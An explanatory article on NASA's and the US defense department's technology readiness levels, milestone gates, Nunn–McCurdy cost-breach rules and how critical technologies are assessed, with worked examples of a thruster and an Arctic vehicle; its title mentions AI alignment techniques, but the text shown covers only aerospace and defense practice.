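# Technology readiness levels and milestone gates in defense and space programs, and their use for grading AI alignment techniques

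## How weapons and spacecraft are developed, and why the moment of commitment matters

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a grade from 1 to 9 for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology, from basic principles to proven use in actual operation. NASA devised the scale, and the US Department of Defense later tied it to milestone gates, the reviews a program must pass before it can enter its next phase and receive money for it. Both agencies aim to avoid spending large sums on projects that depend on inventions nobody has yet made to work. A newer question is whether the same grades would suit AI alignment techniques, methods for making an AI system pursue intended goals or for finding out whether it does.

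The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits weapon and space programs and reports to Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programs, on which the Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion. Major programs now take just over 12 years on average from program start to a first usable capability. Most of that money is spent after a single decision, and the process leading up to that decision explains why technologies are graded.

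### From concept to production in a weapon program

A major weapon ordinarily goes through five phases. The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020), the instruction that governs this process, puts three lettered milestones between them.

A program enters the acquisition process when officials agree that a military need calls for new equipment. In the first phase, analysts compare the candidates, perhaps a new aircraft and an upgrade of an old one, and choose a concept. Milestone A then authorizes the second phase, technology maturation and risk reduction, and lets the program office ask companies for proposals. Officials also identify at Milestone A which technologies engineers will have to mature in the second phase. Several companies normally compete in that phase, so the program can continue if one design fails. They test new technology in a relevant environment,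 which reproduces the conditions most likely to make the technology fail.

Milestone B is the moment of commitment. It authorizes engineering and manufacturing development, in which contractors complete the detailed design, then build and try out test articles, and it commits the money for those contracts. The program formally starts at this point, when the official in charge approves its baseline (its cost, schedule and performance targets). To pass the review, the program must show that it has reduced its risks enough to justify "a commitment to design, development and production". The department is therefore supposed to be confident about production one milestone before it begins.

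Milestone C authorizes production and deployment, beginning with small batches. After operational testing, officials hold a further review to decide whether full-rate production can begin. The last phase is operations and support, which runs until the military disposes of the system.

Ships and satellites often don't follow this pattern, because each one costs so much that the military builds none purely for testing. It tests the first one and then puts it into service. The department allows such programs to combine Milestones B and C, so it can commit to developing and building a system on the same day.

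Some programs skip the lettered milestones. The Middle Tier of Acquisition is a separate pathway for prototyping or fielding a system within five years. In 2026, GAO counted 23 costly programs on it, with planned spending of at least $49 billion.

### NASA's two phases

NASA divides a project into two phases, as GAO's *NASA* (2026) explains. Formulation takes the project from a concept to a preliminary design. Implementation covers final design, building, launch and operation.

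Formulation covers Phases A and B. In Phase A, the team estimates rough ranges for cost and schedule and checks that its requirements and proposed architecture fit the mission. In Phase B, it finishes developing the technology and completes the preliminary design, which then goes to the preliminary design review. At key decision point C, the confirmation decision, senior leaders decide whether and how the project goes ahead and set its cost and schedule baselines. A confirmed project moves through final design and fabrication (Phase C), then assembly, testing and launch (Phase D), and then operations and closeout.

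Confirmation is therefore NASA's counterpart to Milestone B. The Department of Defense also holds a preliminary design review before Milestone B, unless the official in charge waives it. The main difference is that NASA has no separate production decision later on at which to reconsider a project, because it usually builds one spacecraft where the military buys hundreds of missiles. Of the 36 major NASA projects in 2026 (those costing over $250 million), 18 had passed confirmation and were in development. Another 17 were still in formulation and had no baseline to overrun. The last, the Commercial Crew Program, follows its own rules.

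### Baselines, cost growth and who decides

Cost growth is the rise in a program's estimated or actual cost over its baseline, normally adjusted for inflation. If an estimate doubles before Milestone B or before confirmation, the increase does not count as cost growth, because officials have not yet set the baseline. Measured cost growth therefore depends on when they set it as well as on how well engineers do their work.

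NASA keeps two sets of targets. The management agreement binds the project manager, who controls some reserves of money and time. The agency baseline commitment is looser because it adds reserves that headquarters may hold back, and outsiders judge the agency against it. A project can therefore use up its manager's reserves and still show no cost or schedule growth against the baseline commitment.

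A rising cost total also does not always mean that something went wrong. GAO found that 46 of 72 major weapon programs with available data reported higher costs than a year earlier. Among the 32 programs it examined more closely, one of the two largest contributions to the increase came from the Navy's decision to buy more aircraft carriers. A single project can also account for most of a portfolio's overrun. In 2026, NASA's projects in development had a combined overrun of nearly $4.7 billion, and GAO traced almost three quarters of that to the Orion crew capsule.

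Four parties are involved in developing a weapon or spacecraft. The program manager runs the work, proposes the strategy and presents the case at each review. The milestone decision authority makes the decision. In the Department of Defense, that person is the "sole and final" authority, and boards and staff advise. The under secretary for acquisition typically fills this role for the most expensive or technically complex programs, and the acquisition chief of the Army, Navy or Air Force fills it for many others. At NASA, the associate administrator decides on projects above $2 billion, and the heads of the mission directorates decide on cheaper ones. Congress provides the money and writes the laws the others must follow. GAO inspects the results and recommends changes, but it cannot stop a program. Its *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) criticizes the Department of Defense, which has yet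 to carry out many of the hundreds of recommendations GAO has given it.

The second of these roles is moving to new officials called portfolio acquisition executives. The Pentagon's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (November 2025) gives these executives the power to direct programs and move money among them. Congress wrote the post into law in the defense act for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*. A notice on Air Force modernization programs, AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), describes a memorandum that gives the executives milestone authority, with exceptions for some of the largest programs. The milestones themselves remain in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, lists no revision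 of the governing instruction since November 2021. But the person who decides whether a program passes a milestone is increasingly the person the department also holds responsible for delivering quickly.

### The Nunn–McCurdy rule

Congress has one crude tool for dealing with programs that overrun after commitment, the Nunn–McCurdy Act of 1982. It requires the Defense Department to report any major defense acquisition program whose unit cost grows past set thresholds, and in bad cases to reconsider the program. A program counts as major if the department expects to spend more than $1 billion on its research, development and testing, or more than $4.5 billion on procurement, in 2024 dollars.

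The law tracks two unit costs, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* defines as follows:

- Program acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + construction) ÷ number of units bought
- Procurement unit cost = procurement ÷ number of units to be bought

A large enough rise in either one is a breach. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* sets the thresholds, which exclude inflation.

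| Breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Meeting the test in either column is enough. The department may revise a baseline, so without the second column a program could grow by 14 percent, get a new baseline, and grow by 14 percent again.

After a significant breach, the department must notify Congress. After a critical breach, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to find the root cause and reassess the program. The Secretary must then terminate it unless he or she certifies to Congress within a 60-day window that it should continue. The certification must state that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would be adequate, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the program is a higher priority than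 those whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its management can control costs. If the program continues, the Secretary must restructure it and normally rescind its latest milestone approval. With limited exceptions, the department cannot sign further contracts for the program until it receives a new approval.

NASA works under a similar law with different thresholds. According to GAO, the agency must report to Congress when a project's development cost is likely to exceed its baseline by 15 percent or a milestone is likely to slip by six months. If the cost exceeds the baseline by more than 30 percent, Congress must reauthorize the project for work to continue beyond a set period.

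Breaches of the defense rule have become rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports 24 breaches over ten years beginning in 2012, or 2.4 a year, and half of them were critical. The average over the 13 years from 1997 was about 5.7 a year. The report also found that more than half of the breaches between 2012 and 2021 occurred in production, after Milestone C, and that the department's own decision to buy fewer units was a direct cause in some cases. That timing supports a complaint in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight, that the law takes effect too late. The fact sheet also objects that the Secretary has wide power to recertify a program that has breached, and that the law doesn't cover operations and support, which generally make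 up two thirds or more of a system's lifetime cost. Middle Tier programs are also exempt, whatever they cost.

### What a late failure costs

An invented example shows why it matters when a flaw is discovered. Suppose a military service wants 100 long-range drones that depend on a new lightweight battery. It expects to spend $2 billion on development and $20 million per drone on production, or another $2 billion, so each drone costs $40 million in total. The battery loses power in extreme cold, and a specialist team costing $4 million a month needs ten months to fix it.

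If the team finds the flaw before Milestone B, fixing it costs $40 million. The program starts ten months late, but no large workforce is standing by. Officials can still choose an off-ramp, which means replacing the immature technology with an older battery and accepting a shorter range. Whatever they choose goes into the estimate before anyone sets a baseline.

If the flaw comes to light two years after Milestone B instead, the specialists still cost $40 million. But by then the main contractor has hired its full workforce, and half of those people, at $20 million a month, have nothing useful to do until the battery works. The service cannot easily send them away, because it has signed a contract that pays for them and it will need them again. Ten months of waiting costs $200 million. The repaired battery is heavier, and other engineers have already designed the wing, landing gear and cooling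 system around the old one. Redesign costs another $200 million, and rebuilding the prototypes costs $120 million. The total is $560 million, fourteen times what the same fault would have cost if found earlier.

This overrun would not trigger the Nunn–McCurdy rule. Spread over 100 drones, the extra $560 million raises the unit cost from $40 million to $45.6 million, or 14 percent. If the service then cut its order to 80 drones to save money, the total cost would fall to $4.16 billion, but the unit cost would rise to $52 million, 30 percent over the baseline, and the program would be in critical breach. NASA's test uses development cost, so the same $560 million on a $2 billion baseline would count as 28 percent growth. That is enough to require a report to Congress, but just short of the level at which the program would need congressional permission to continue.

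Real programs are just as hard to leave. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate program from 20 ships to two in November 2025, after years of unstable design. According to GAO, the Navy plans to use $2 billion to find other work for the shipyard and to train and keep its workers. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for its GPS satellites before its acquisition executive recommended cancellation in late 2025. GAO criticized the frigate program for an unfinished design and the GPS program for neglecting user feedback, and neither case proves that immature technology was to blame. In both, the trouble became undeniable only after the contracts, staff and suppliers were in place.

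GAO also concludes that the department commits too much too early, whatever the state of the technology. It blames a budget process in which programs must secure long-term funding before they know what the military needs, and officials rush to spend money for fear of losing it to another program. GAO cites the Army's augmented-reality headset. After eight years and three separate efforts, nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions are going into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs. GAO wants the department to work in short cycles, as leading companies do, and to increase investment as the product is shown to work.

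That would make each bet smaller, but somebody would still have to place it, and a frigate or a space telescope does not divide neatly into small bets. Eventually an official has to sign large contracts that depend on technology built and tested by other people, who usually want it funded. The official needs a way to tell, before committing, whether the technology is ready.

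## The nine readiness levels and what each requires

NASA began looking for such a test in 1969, at the peak of the Apollo program. The agency was planning space stations, and its planners suggested a "technology readiness review" to establish whether anyone could build them yet. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017), a history of the scale, compares this with the flight readiness review, at which engineers check that a vehicle is fit to take off. NASA never built the station it was planning, but the idea of the review survived.

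### From seven levels to nine

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. It had seven levels, which nobody formally defined for another fifteen years. In the late 1970s, Sadin wrote in *OAST System Technology Planning* that the purpose of NASA's research program was to bring technology to "a level of readiness for transfer to planned programs", and that this often required a test flight in an aircraft or in space.

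Some NASA projects tried out new concepts, while others adapted technology for particular missions, and Héder reports that the handoff between them failed too often. A researcher might call a device finished once it worked on a bench, but a mission manager needed to know that it would survive the launch. When NASA's managers compared successful and failed handoffs, they found that the successful research projects had developed their technology almost to flight readiness.

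The scale gave both groups one way to describe how far a technology had come. Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen (1988) presented it in a conference paper, *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems*, which a journal published in 1989. It was part of a broader change of strategy they proposed. NASA had mostly developed technology because a large program such as Apollo needed it, an approach they called "pull". They wanted to add "push", in which researchers develop a technology before any mission needs it. Such a technology has no mission on which it could be proven, so NASA needed some other record of its progress. The seven levels replaced four looser labels: basic research, feasibility, development and demonstration.

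The 1989 version had two features that later users mostly dropped. It set different thresholds for different kinds of hardware. Electronic circuits could join a mission at level 5, after ground tests, but propulsion had to reach at least level 6 and preferably 7. It also let research programs overlap, with general research covering levels 1 to 4 and focused programs covering levels 3 to 7, so neither group had to hand over its work at a fixed point.

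The original scale ended with a system validated in space. John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s to cover the finished product and its use on a real mission, and NASA put the nine-level scale into its 1991 technology plan. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a white paper that became the standard account, gave every level a description, an example and a typical cost.

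### The nine definitions

The table uses the current wording of NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide*, which differs little from Mankins's.

| TRL | NASA's definition | What engineers test | Setting | Evidence that earns the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Nothing yet | None | Peer-reviewed research behind the concept |
| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | Nothing yet | None | A written description of the application, its feasibility and its benefit |
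| 3 | Analytical and experimental proof-of-concept of critical function and/or characteristics | The critical function alone | Analysis and laboratory | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in laboratory environment | A breadboard | Laboratory | Test performance that agrees with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
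| 5 | Component and/or brassboard validated in relevant environment | A brassboard | Relevant environment | Test performance that agrees with predictions, and a definition of what must change at full scale |
| 6 | System/sub-system model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A working prototype close to the final product | Relevant environment | Test performance that agrees with predictions |
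| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | A prototype or engineering unit close to the final product | Operational environment | Test performance that agrees with predictions |
| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration | The final product | Qualification tests, usually on the ground | Test performance that meets requirements and predictions, with life tests where needed |
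| 9 | Actual system flight proven through successful mission operations | The final product | Operational environment, on a real mission | Recorded results of the mission |

As a technology moves up the levels, the article being tested increases in fidelity, meaning how closely it resembles the final product. A breadboard demonstrates only function, without regard to shape or size, and often consists of shop-bought parts. A brassboard uses as much of the final product as possible and begins to address problems of scale. A prototype has the form and function of the final product at a representative size.

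The other is the realism of the setting. In a laboratory environment, engineers show that the principle works and can ignore the conditions of actual use. A relevant environment adds only the conditions most likely to make the technology fail. An operational environment is where the product will actually be used, which for a spacecraft means space or the surface of a planet.

A relevant environment therefore includes far fewer conditions than space does. NASA gives the example of a space camera that is mature except for its two mirrors. The distance between them must stay constant to within a fraction of a micrometer. To reach TRL 6, engineers build the mirrors and their supporting structure at full size and expose them to the conditions most likely to move the mirrors, which are launch vibration and the distortion that heating and cooling cause.

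At TRL 8, the article is now the final product, but engineers normally qualify it in ground facilities, so the test setting can be less realistic than at TRL 7. The Cassini and Galileo spacecraft were at TRL 8 after they had passed their tests but before they flew.

The last column of the table requires test results to agree with a prediction from TRL 3 to TRL 8. Ground tests can't cover everything that will happen in flight, so engineers rely on a model for the rest and use the tests to check whether they can trust it. A device doesn't meet the criterion if its designers can't explain why it works, however well it performs.

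### One thruster from level 1 to level 9

Suppose a deep-space probe needs a new electric thruster that vaporizes solid magnesium, charges the vapor electrically and expels it at high speed. The thruster must deliver 80 millinewtons of thrust, about the weight of eight paper clips, for 8,000 hours.

The work reaches TRL 1 when physicists publish peer-reviewed measurements of how easily magnesium vapor takes a charge. It reaches TRL 2 when an engineer writes up the application. Magnesium stores compactly as a solid, so the probe could do without a heavy pressurized tank. Rough calculations suggest it would produce enough thrust, but no experiment yet supports the idea. At TRL 3, nobody has built a thruster, but a laboratory team vaporizes a few grams of magnesium, accelerates the charged vapor and finds that its speed matches the prediction.

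For TRL 4 the team assembles a breadboard from a heater, a discharge channel and commercial power supplies. The breadboard produces 20 millinewtons for a few minutes in a vacuum chamber, as the model predicted. The team writes down which flight conditions will matter and identifies erosion of the channel wall as the process most likely to end the thruster's life. Testing in a vacuum is not enough to raise the thruster to TRL 5, and NASA's examples of TRL 4 include a 100-kilowatt plasma engine that had run for ten hours in total in a laboratory vacuum chamber.

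At TRL 5 the team runs a brassboard with a realistic tank, feed line and power electronics. The chamber now also cycles through the temperatures the probe will meet. Engineers measure how fast the wall wears and work out what will change at full size. For TRL 6 they build a full-size prototype of the whole propulsion subsystem, shake it as a rocket launch would, and run it through heat, cold and vacuum. The prototype delivers 80 millinewtons of thrust. After 2,000 hours of operation, the wear matches the model, which predicts a life of 11,000 hours.

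The thruster then reaches TRL 7 when a small satellite carries a prototype into space and the change in the satellite's orbit agrees with the predicted thrust. At TRL 8, the unit that will fly on the mission passes its acceptance tests, and an identical unit completes a life test of more than 8,000 hours. The thruster reaches TRL 9 when the probe has used it successfully on its mission and the operators have the records to show it.

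### Hard cases

The boundary between TRL 6 and TRL 7 matters most because a technology must leave the test facility to cross it. For TRL 6, Mankins accepts a scaled-down model of something similar to the planned application. For TRL 7, the team must demonstrate a prototype of the application itself in space, at or near full size. He adds that both demonstrations serve mainly to give managers confidence, and that researchers learn less from them.

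Most space technologies skip TRL 7. NASA says they usually go straight from TRL 6 to TRL 8, with a separate test flight only where it would remove a critical risk. The agency recommends reaching TRL 6 before the preliminary design review because a technology at that level is about as risky as any new design built by standard engineering practice. A project can therefore meet NASA's main test of readiness with hardware that has never flown.

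NASA's own worked example shows how loosely people can apply the boundary between TRL 6 and TRL 7. Terrain-relative navigation lets a Mars lander find its position by comparing camera images with a map. A prototype reached TRL 6 in 2015 after tests on a helicopter, and TRL 7 the same year after it guided a rocket to two precise vertical landings on Earth. Steering a landing is a much harder test than watching the ground from a helicopter, but NASA defines the operational environment of space equipment as space or a planetary environment. The system was meant for Mars, so a strict assessor would have left it at TRL 6. The TRL 6 heading in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a table from the agency's Earth science technology office, specifies a demonstration in an "operational" environment, but the description beside it specifies a relevant one.

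Engineers cannot test some hardware realistically on Earth. Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through a spray of liquid droplets. Weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works, and no ground facility reproduces all three for long enough. Space is then the only relevant environment, so the team has to fly a working model to reach TRL 6. Mankins estimates that reaching TRL 6 costs a fraction of what TRL 7 does when engineers can test on the ground, and nearly as much when they cannot. A project that must reach TRL 6 before its baseline would therefore need a separate space mission first. A manager who cannot afford one must either accept a lower level or choose another design.

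The level of proven hardware falls when its use changes. NASA's guide gives the example of a technology that has worked in low Earth orbit, which is at TRL 9 for another Earth-observing satellite but may be at TRL 4 for a landing on Venus. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its engineering handbook, says that as a rule of thumb, the level drops to 5, at least at first, if the environment or the surrounding design has changed. Engineers can raise it to 6 or 7 if they show that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones. The appendix warns that teams often skimp on this work because they assume that equipment with a flight record needs no further development.

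Improvements to existing systems also start at a lower level. Mankins holds that a new engine for an existing reusable launch vehicle, for example, must begin again at whatever level its evidence supports. A TRL applies to a particular design in a particular use, so "this battery is at TRL 9" is incomplete. The environment can also change while the design stays the same. Héder gives the example of SHA-1, a method for producing a short fingerprint of a digital file. It was once secure in practice, but by 2015 computing had become cheap enough for a forger to defeat it for roughly $100,000. He concludes that a level for information technology needs a date as well as a named environment.

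Software fits the scale badly in other ways too. NASA's software definitions require, for example, that a prototype work on realistic problems at full scale at TRL 6, and that programmers have thoroughly debugged the program and integrated it with the operational hardware by TRL 8. Leete, Romero and colleagues' team reviewed fourteen planned science instruments in 2013, and their paper, *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*, reports that the developers generally did not accept the software levels as valid or useful. One group gave its simple, routine flight software the lowest rating in the instrument because nobody had started writing it. The reviewers considered several cases and found none in which a separate software rating meant much.

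That group had failed to distinguish a product nobody has built yet from a technology nobody knows how to build. Engineers at NASA's Goddard center avoid this mistake with electronics by following a local convention. If they can make a box from flight-qualified parts by ordinary methods, they assign it TRL 6 and mark it "no new technology", even if they haven't built it yet. Software has no equally settled list of proven parts and ordinary methods. NASA's best practices guide covers systems that contain software, but not the maturity of the software itself, which other rules cover.

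### What a level does not measure

NASA's handbook describes a TRL as a record of a technology's "performance history". It covers what engineers have already demonstrated and under what conditions, though people often assume it measures other things too.

A high level does not mean that a technology is useful or performs well. The fuel cells on the space shuttle were at TRL 9, and NASA notes that a major improvement to them would have begun at TRL 1. The improved cell might have produced far more power, but only the old one had been proven in flight. A technology can also be fully proven when nobody wants to buy it.

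A level, whether high or low, also isn't a probability of success. Leete and colleagues warn that a high TRL guarantees nothing, because a supplier may close, a factory may move, or the few people who know how to make a difficult part may leave. They see early maturity as a way to remove the kind of risk that, in NASA's experience, causes most large development problems. Héder supposes that the same share of technologies, d, fails at each of the eight steps up the scale. The share that reaches TRL 9 is then (1 − d)⁸, which is 66 percent if d is 5 percent and 17 percent if d is 20 percent. Someone who knows only that a technology is at TRL 1 can't tell which figure applies.

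A TRL also gives little indication of how much money or time a project still needs. The levels are ranked but not evenly spaced, so TRL 6 is not two thirds of the way to TRL 9. Mankins describes the cost of the first two levels as very low, since general research budgets cover it. He expects TRL 4 to cost several times as much as TRL 3, and TRL 5 several times as much as TRL 4, with the highest cost typically at TRL 8. Héder cites a Boeing chief scientist who found in 2008 that most of the company's projects reached TRL 6 before it had committed a tenth of the total funds. The time between levels also varies. Terrain-relative navigation took fifteen years to get from TRL 1 to TRL 2, passed TRL 6 and TRL 7 in a single year, and reached TRL 9 on Mars in 2021. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years.

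This uneven cost explains much of the scale's appeal to anyone who has to commit money. If most of the expense lies above TRL 6, an official who waits for TRL 6 before committing can still cancel before most of the money is spent. But Mankins and Boeing describe aerospace, and the argument would be reversed for a technology that was expensive to demonstrate and cheap to deploy.

### The spread to Europe and Héder's critique

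Experts now regard the scale as the most common measure of whether a new technology is ready to go into a product, according to GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*. The US Department of Defense adopted it from NASA, other armed forces followed, and the European Space Agency (ESA) adopted it in the mid-2000s. ESA's *Technology Readiness Levels Handbook for Space Applications* (2008) kept close to NASA's definitions and reused its drawing of the scale as a thermometer, but added advice on software. In 2013 the International Organization for Standardization issued ISO 16290, a standard for space systems that gives three examples for each level and lists the documented achievements an assessor should look for. ESA then replaced its own definitions with those in ISO 16290.

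The European Union applied the scale outside aerospace. In 2011 an expert group on industrial technologies recommended using it across EU research funding, and the EU included TRLs in many calls for proposals under Horizon 2020, which began awarding money in 2014. A call might require projects to start at TRL 3 and finish at TRL 5. The subjects ranged from nanotechnology to transport, and the definitions became shorter and more general. At TRL 7, for instance, "space environment" became "operational environment", which applicants could interpret to suit almost any field.

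Héder argues that the scale lost precision over time. The separate thresholds for electronics and propulsion disappeared, as did the overlap between research programs, and funders began to set hard boundaries at arbitrary levels. NASA's research office normally kept a technology until TRL 7, partly because much of what its developers knew was hard to pass on. Under the EU's rules, one organization could stop at TRL 6 and another could start there, which recreated the handoff problem that Sadin and his colleagues had tried to fix.

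He also criticizes the EU's approach to funding and failure. One EU scheme offered projects €1 million to €2 million, and at most €3 million, to go from TRL 6 to TRL 9, about the same as other calls offered for the much cheaper middle levels. NASA's 1991 plan assumed that managers would end enough research projects each year to free 15 to 20 percent of the basic research budget for new ones. The EU's expert group, by contrast, treated drop-outs as a defect to eliminate and described the return on its demonstration stage as "de-facto guaranteed".

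Héder's critique of the policy's design is persuasive, but it offers little evidence about the policy's results. He relied on public documents and wrote in 2016 and 2017, when hardly any of the projects had finished, and he gives no figures showing that the scale led to worse funding decisions. He also credits the scale with giving a fragmented continent a shared vocabulary and encouraging people to test things and record the results. EARTO, an association of European research organizations, had made a similar criticism earlier. Its assessment, which Hungary's research office published as *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) scale as a planning tool for innovation management* (2014), concluded that the scale clearly needed adapting for EU funding.

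Some fields have since adapted the scale. The European Commission's researcher site, EURAXESS, has a version for medicines in which TRL 1 to 4 cover basic research and preclinical studies and TRL 5 covers the application to begin trials of a new drug. This partly meets the demand for definitions that suit each discipline. However, applicants assign their own level, which the site describes as "self-declared". NASA found that even its own instrument teams, working from common definitions, graded themselves inconsistently. Research groups applying for grants also have an incentive to settle doubtful cases in their own favor.

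## Assessing readiness: choosing the critical technologies and judging the evidence

Large defense and space programs hold a technology readiness assessment, a review that names a program's critical technologies and uses evidence to assign each one a level. They are not supposed to rely on self-declared levels. Three guides explain how to run these assessments. NASA's best practices guide came from a committee that met weekly in 2014 and had members from every NASA center. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) took seven years and involved more than 180 experts. The Pentagon's research and engineering office issued a guidebook in February 2025.

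GAO's *Our Guide to Tech Readiness* lists five steps: plan the assessment and pick the team, identify the critical technologies, assess them, write the report, and use the findings. NASA divides the work differently, but in both processes engineers break the system into parts, decide which are both necessary and new, gather test evidence on those, assign levels, and plan further work on any that fall short.

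### Breaking the system into parts

The breakdown runs from the whole system to its subsystems, then to assemblies and single elements, and engineers have to choose how far down to go. If they stop too high, they overlook a new component inside a familiar subsystem. If they go too low, every part looks ordinary, because even a radically new machine consists mostly of standard bolts and wires.

NASA has engineers demonstrate a technology at the lowest level of the system where the new performance appears and the connections to everything else are ordinary. If two new elements provide a new capability only when combined, engineers test them together. A connection can also be a new technology. NASA's example is a data link, which is routine at 10 kilobits per second but would need development at 10 terabits per second.

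### The two-part test

GAO considers a technology critical if it is both necessary and new. It is necessary if the system needs it to meet performance requirements within the planned cost and schedule, and new if it is novel or used in a novel way. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook, as GAO quotes it, has a similar test but also includes necessary technologies that aren't new if they lie in an area that poses "major technological risk" during detailed design or demonstration.

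NASA uses a flow chart to decide which elements of a system are new. An element is "new technology" if its function is novel, or if its performance, form or environment goes beyond anything engineers have demonstrated. It is "heritage" if it has already worked in operation, in the same form and in conditions at least as harsh, its manufacturing process hasn't changed, and the new system can accommodate it. Everything else is "standard engineering". Only new technology that the mission requires counts as critical.

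Suppose an army wants a driverless vehicle to carry two tonnes of supplies 300 kilometers across sea ice at temperatures down to −45°C. The vehicle's designers propose five subsystems.

| Subsystem | Necessary? | New? | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar that measures the ice ahead, so the vehicle can avoid thin patches | Yes | Yes, no vehicle has steered this way | Yes |
| Light rubber tracks, common on ski-resort vehicles | Yes, steel tracks would cut the load to 1.6 tonnes | Yes, nobody has used them below −25°C | Yes |
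| Diesel engine, long used by polar research stations at −50°C | Yes | No | No |
| Cargo crane, a new design made from standard parts | Yes | No, proven methods cover it | No |
| Holographic display for the remote supervisor | No, an ordinary screen would do | Yes | No |

The tracks are the easiest to miss, since anyone can buy them and they count as new only because of the cold. Nobody has built the crane yet, but it is not on the list because engineers know how to build it. Under the Pentagon's wording, it could still be added if they expected major technical trouble with it. The display is the least mature of the five, but the program can drop it and still meet every requirement.

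GAO's phrase about cost and schedule also matters here. A bigger engine might let the vehicle carry two tonnes on steel tracks, but if that engine would exceed the budget, the vehicle still needs the rubber tracks.

### Judging the evidence

NASA provides questions in four groups for each level from TRL 1 to 7. The first group covers what the developer and the customer have agreed on, including the requirements, the relevant environment and the tests. The others cover the results of analysis, the results of tests, and the documents that record both. The assessors need objective evidence for every answer, such as a test report or a signed document, and a technology must satisfy every question to earn the level. NASA provides no questions for TRL 8 and 9 because a flight project's own reviews cover those levels.

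From TRL 4 onward, the team must predict the technology's performance before testing it. Otherwise, the team could run a test and then claim to have expected the result. Assessors ask whether the results fell within the stated uncertainty and, if they didn't, whether the team understands why. If the test revealed behavior that nobody predicted, they also ask whether the team found the root cause and whether the effect is acceptable.

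Suppose the team tows a brassboard of the ice radar across sea ice at −45°C. Its model predicts an average thickness error of 8 ± 3 centimeters. Drilling shows an actual error of 10 centimeters, so the radar reaches TRL 5. If the error were 15 centimeters, or the radar stopped measuring for a minute at a snow ridge, the team would have to explain why before claiming TRL 5.

The tracks have had less testing. Engineers have flexed sample strips on a laboratory rig at room temperature, and the strips behaved as predicted. The engineers have also identified cracking in extreme cold as the likely failure. The tracks are therefore at TRL 4 for this use, although the same tracks are at TRL 9 for use on ski slopes.

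Under NASA's "weakest link" rule, a system's level can be no higher than that of its least mature element. The vehicle is therefore at TRL 4 at most. Its level could be lower than that of any of its parts, because a new arrangement of proven parts may itself need a demonstration. Averaging the levels would hide the least mature part. With the engine at TRL 9, the average for the engine, radar and tracks is 6, but the vehicle can't move if its tracks crack.

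### Planning the missing work

When a critical technology is below its target level, GAO recommends a technology maturation plan, which lists the work needed to reach that level. For the tracks, the plan might call for a full-size set on a prototype chassis, a month in a cold chamber and 1,000 kilometers on ice, at a cost of $6 million over nine months. The team updates the plan after each assessment.

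A readiness level doesn't show how hard it will be to reach the next one, so some agencies add a second method, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty. Engineers estimate what activities the advance will require, what they will cost, how long they will take, and how likely they are to fail. NASA's assessors can add a similar risk rating if the people who called the review ask for one.

GAO gives a manager with an immature technology three choices: use a mature alternative, ask the user to change the requirement, or keep working on the technology. In the example, using the mature alternative, steel tracks, would also mean asking the army to accept a load of 1.6 tonnes. That change is easier to discuss before anyone has designed the chassis. For this reason, NASA recommends three assessments during formulation. The first sets an initial list of critical technologies and a starting level for each,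 the second finalizes the list and measures progress, and the third checks for TRL 6 at the preliminary design review.

### What happens to a part that nobody lists

All of this work covers only the technologies on the list. Suppose the program office leaves the tracks off because dealers already sell them. Nobody then gathers evidence of how they perform in the cold, assigns them a level or writes a plan for them. When the radar reaches TRL 6, the report shows every critical technology at TRL 6, and the official at the milestone gate sees no reason to hesitate. The tracks pass the gate without being assessed, and their first real test may come after the army has signed the development contract.

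Under the weakest-link rule, removing an item from the list can never lower the overall result, and removing the least mature item may raise it. An omission is also harder to catch than a generous grade, because a reader who doubts a TRL 6 can ask for the test report but has no entry to check for a technology left off the list.

In its July 2026 assessment, GAO found that 11 programs had started on the Middle Tier of Acquisition since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies or planning to do so during the effort. Some of them later identified critical technologies anyway, and found technologies that needed more development.

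One was the XM30, the Army's planned replacement for the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. The Army designated it a rapid program in 2018 and named its critical technologies seven years later. Two of the 16, a high-voltage battery and a starter motor generator, were immature. The delay is closer to four years if measured from 2021, when the program first committed funds. Even so, the list came in the same year that the program completed its critical design review, which checks the detailed design before building begins. GAO warns that finding immature technologies so late raises the risk of redesign, which adds cost and delay.

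The other 14 technologies were mature by the time the Army listed them, so the lack of an earlier list may have done less harm than it could have. Program officials told GAO that the vehicle was on track and that they planned to test the two immature items late in fiscal 2026. They also said they had deliberately delayed completing Milestone B to look for ways to speed up production. None of this makes up for the missing early assessment. Without a record in 2018 of which parts of the vehicle depended on unproven technology, nobody could have decided on that basis to develop the battery separately or choose a different one.

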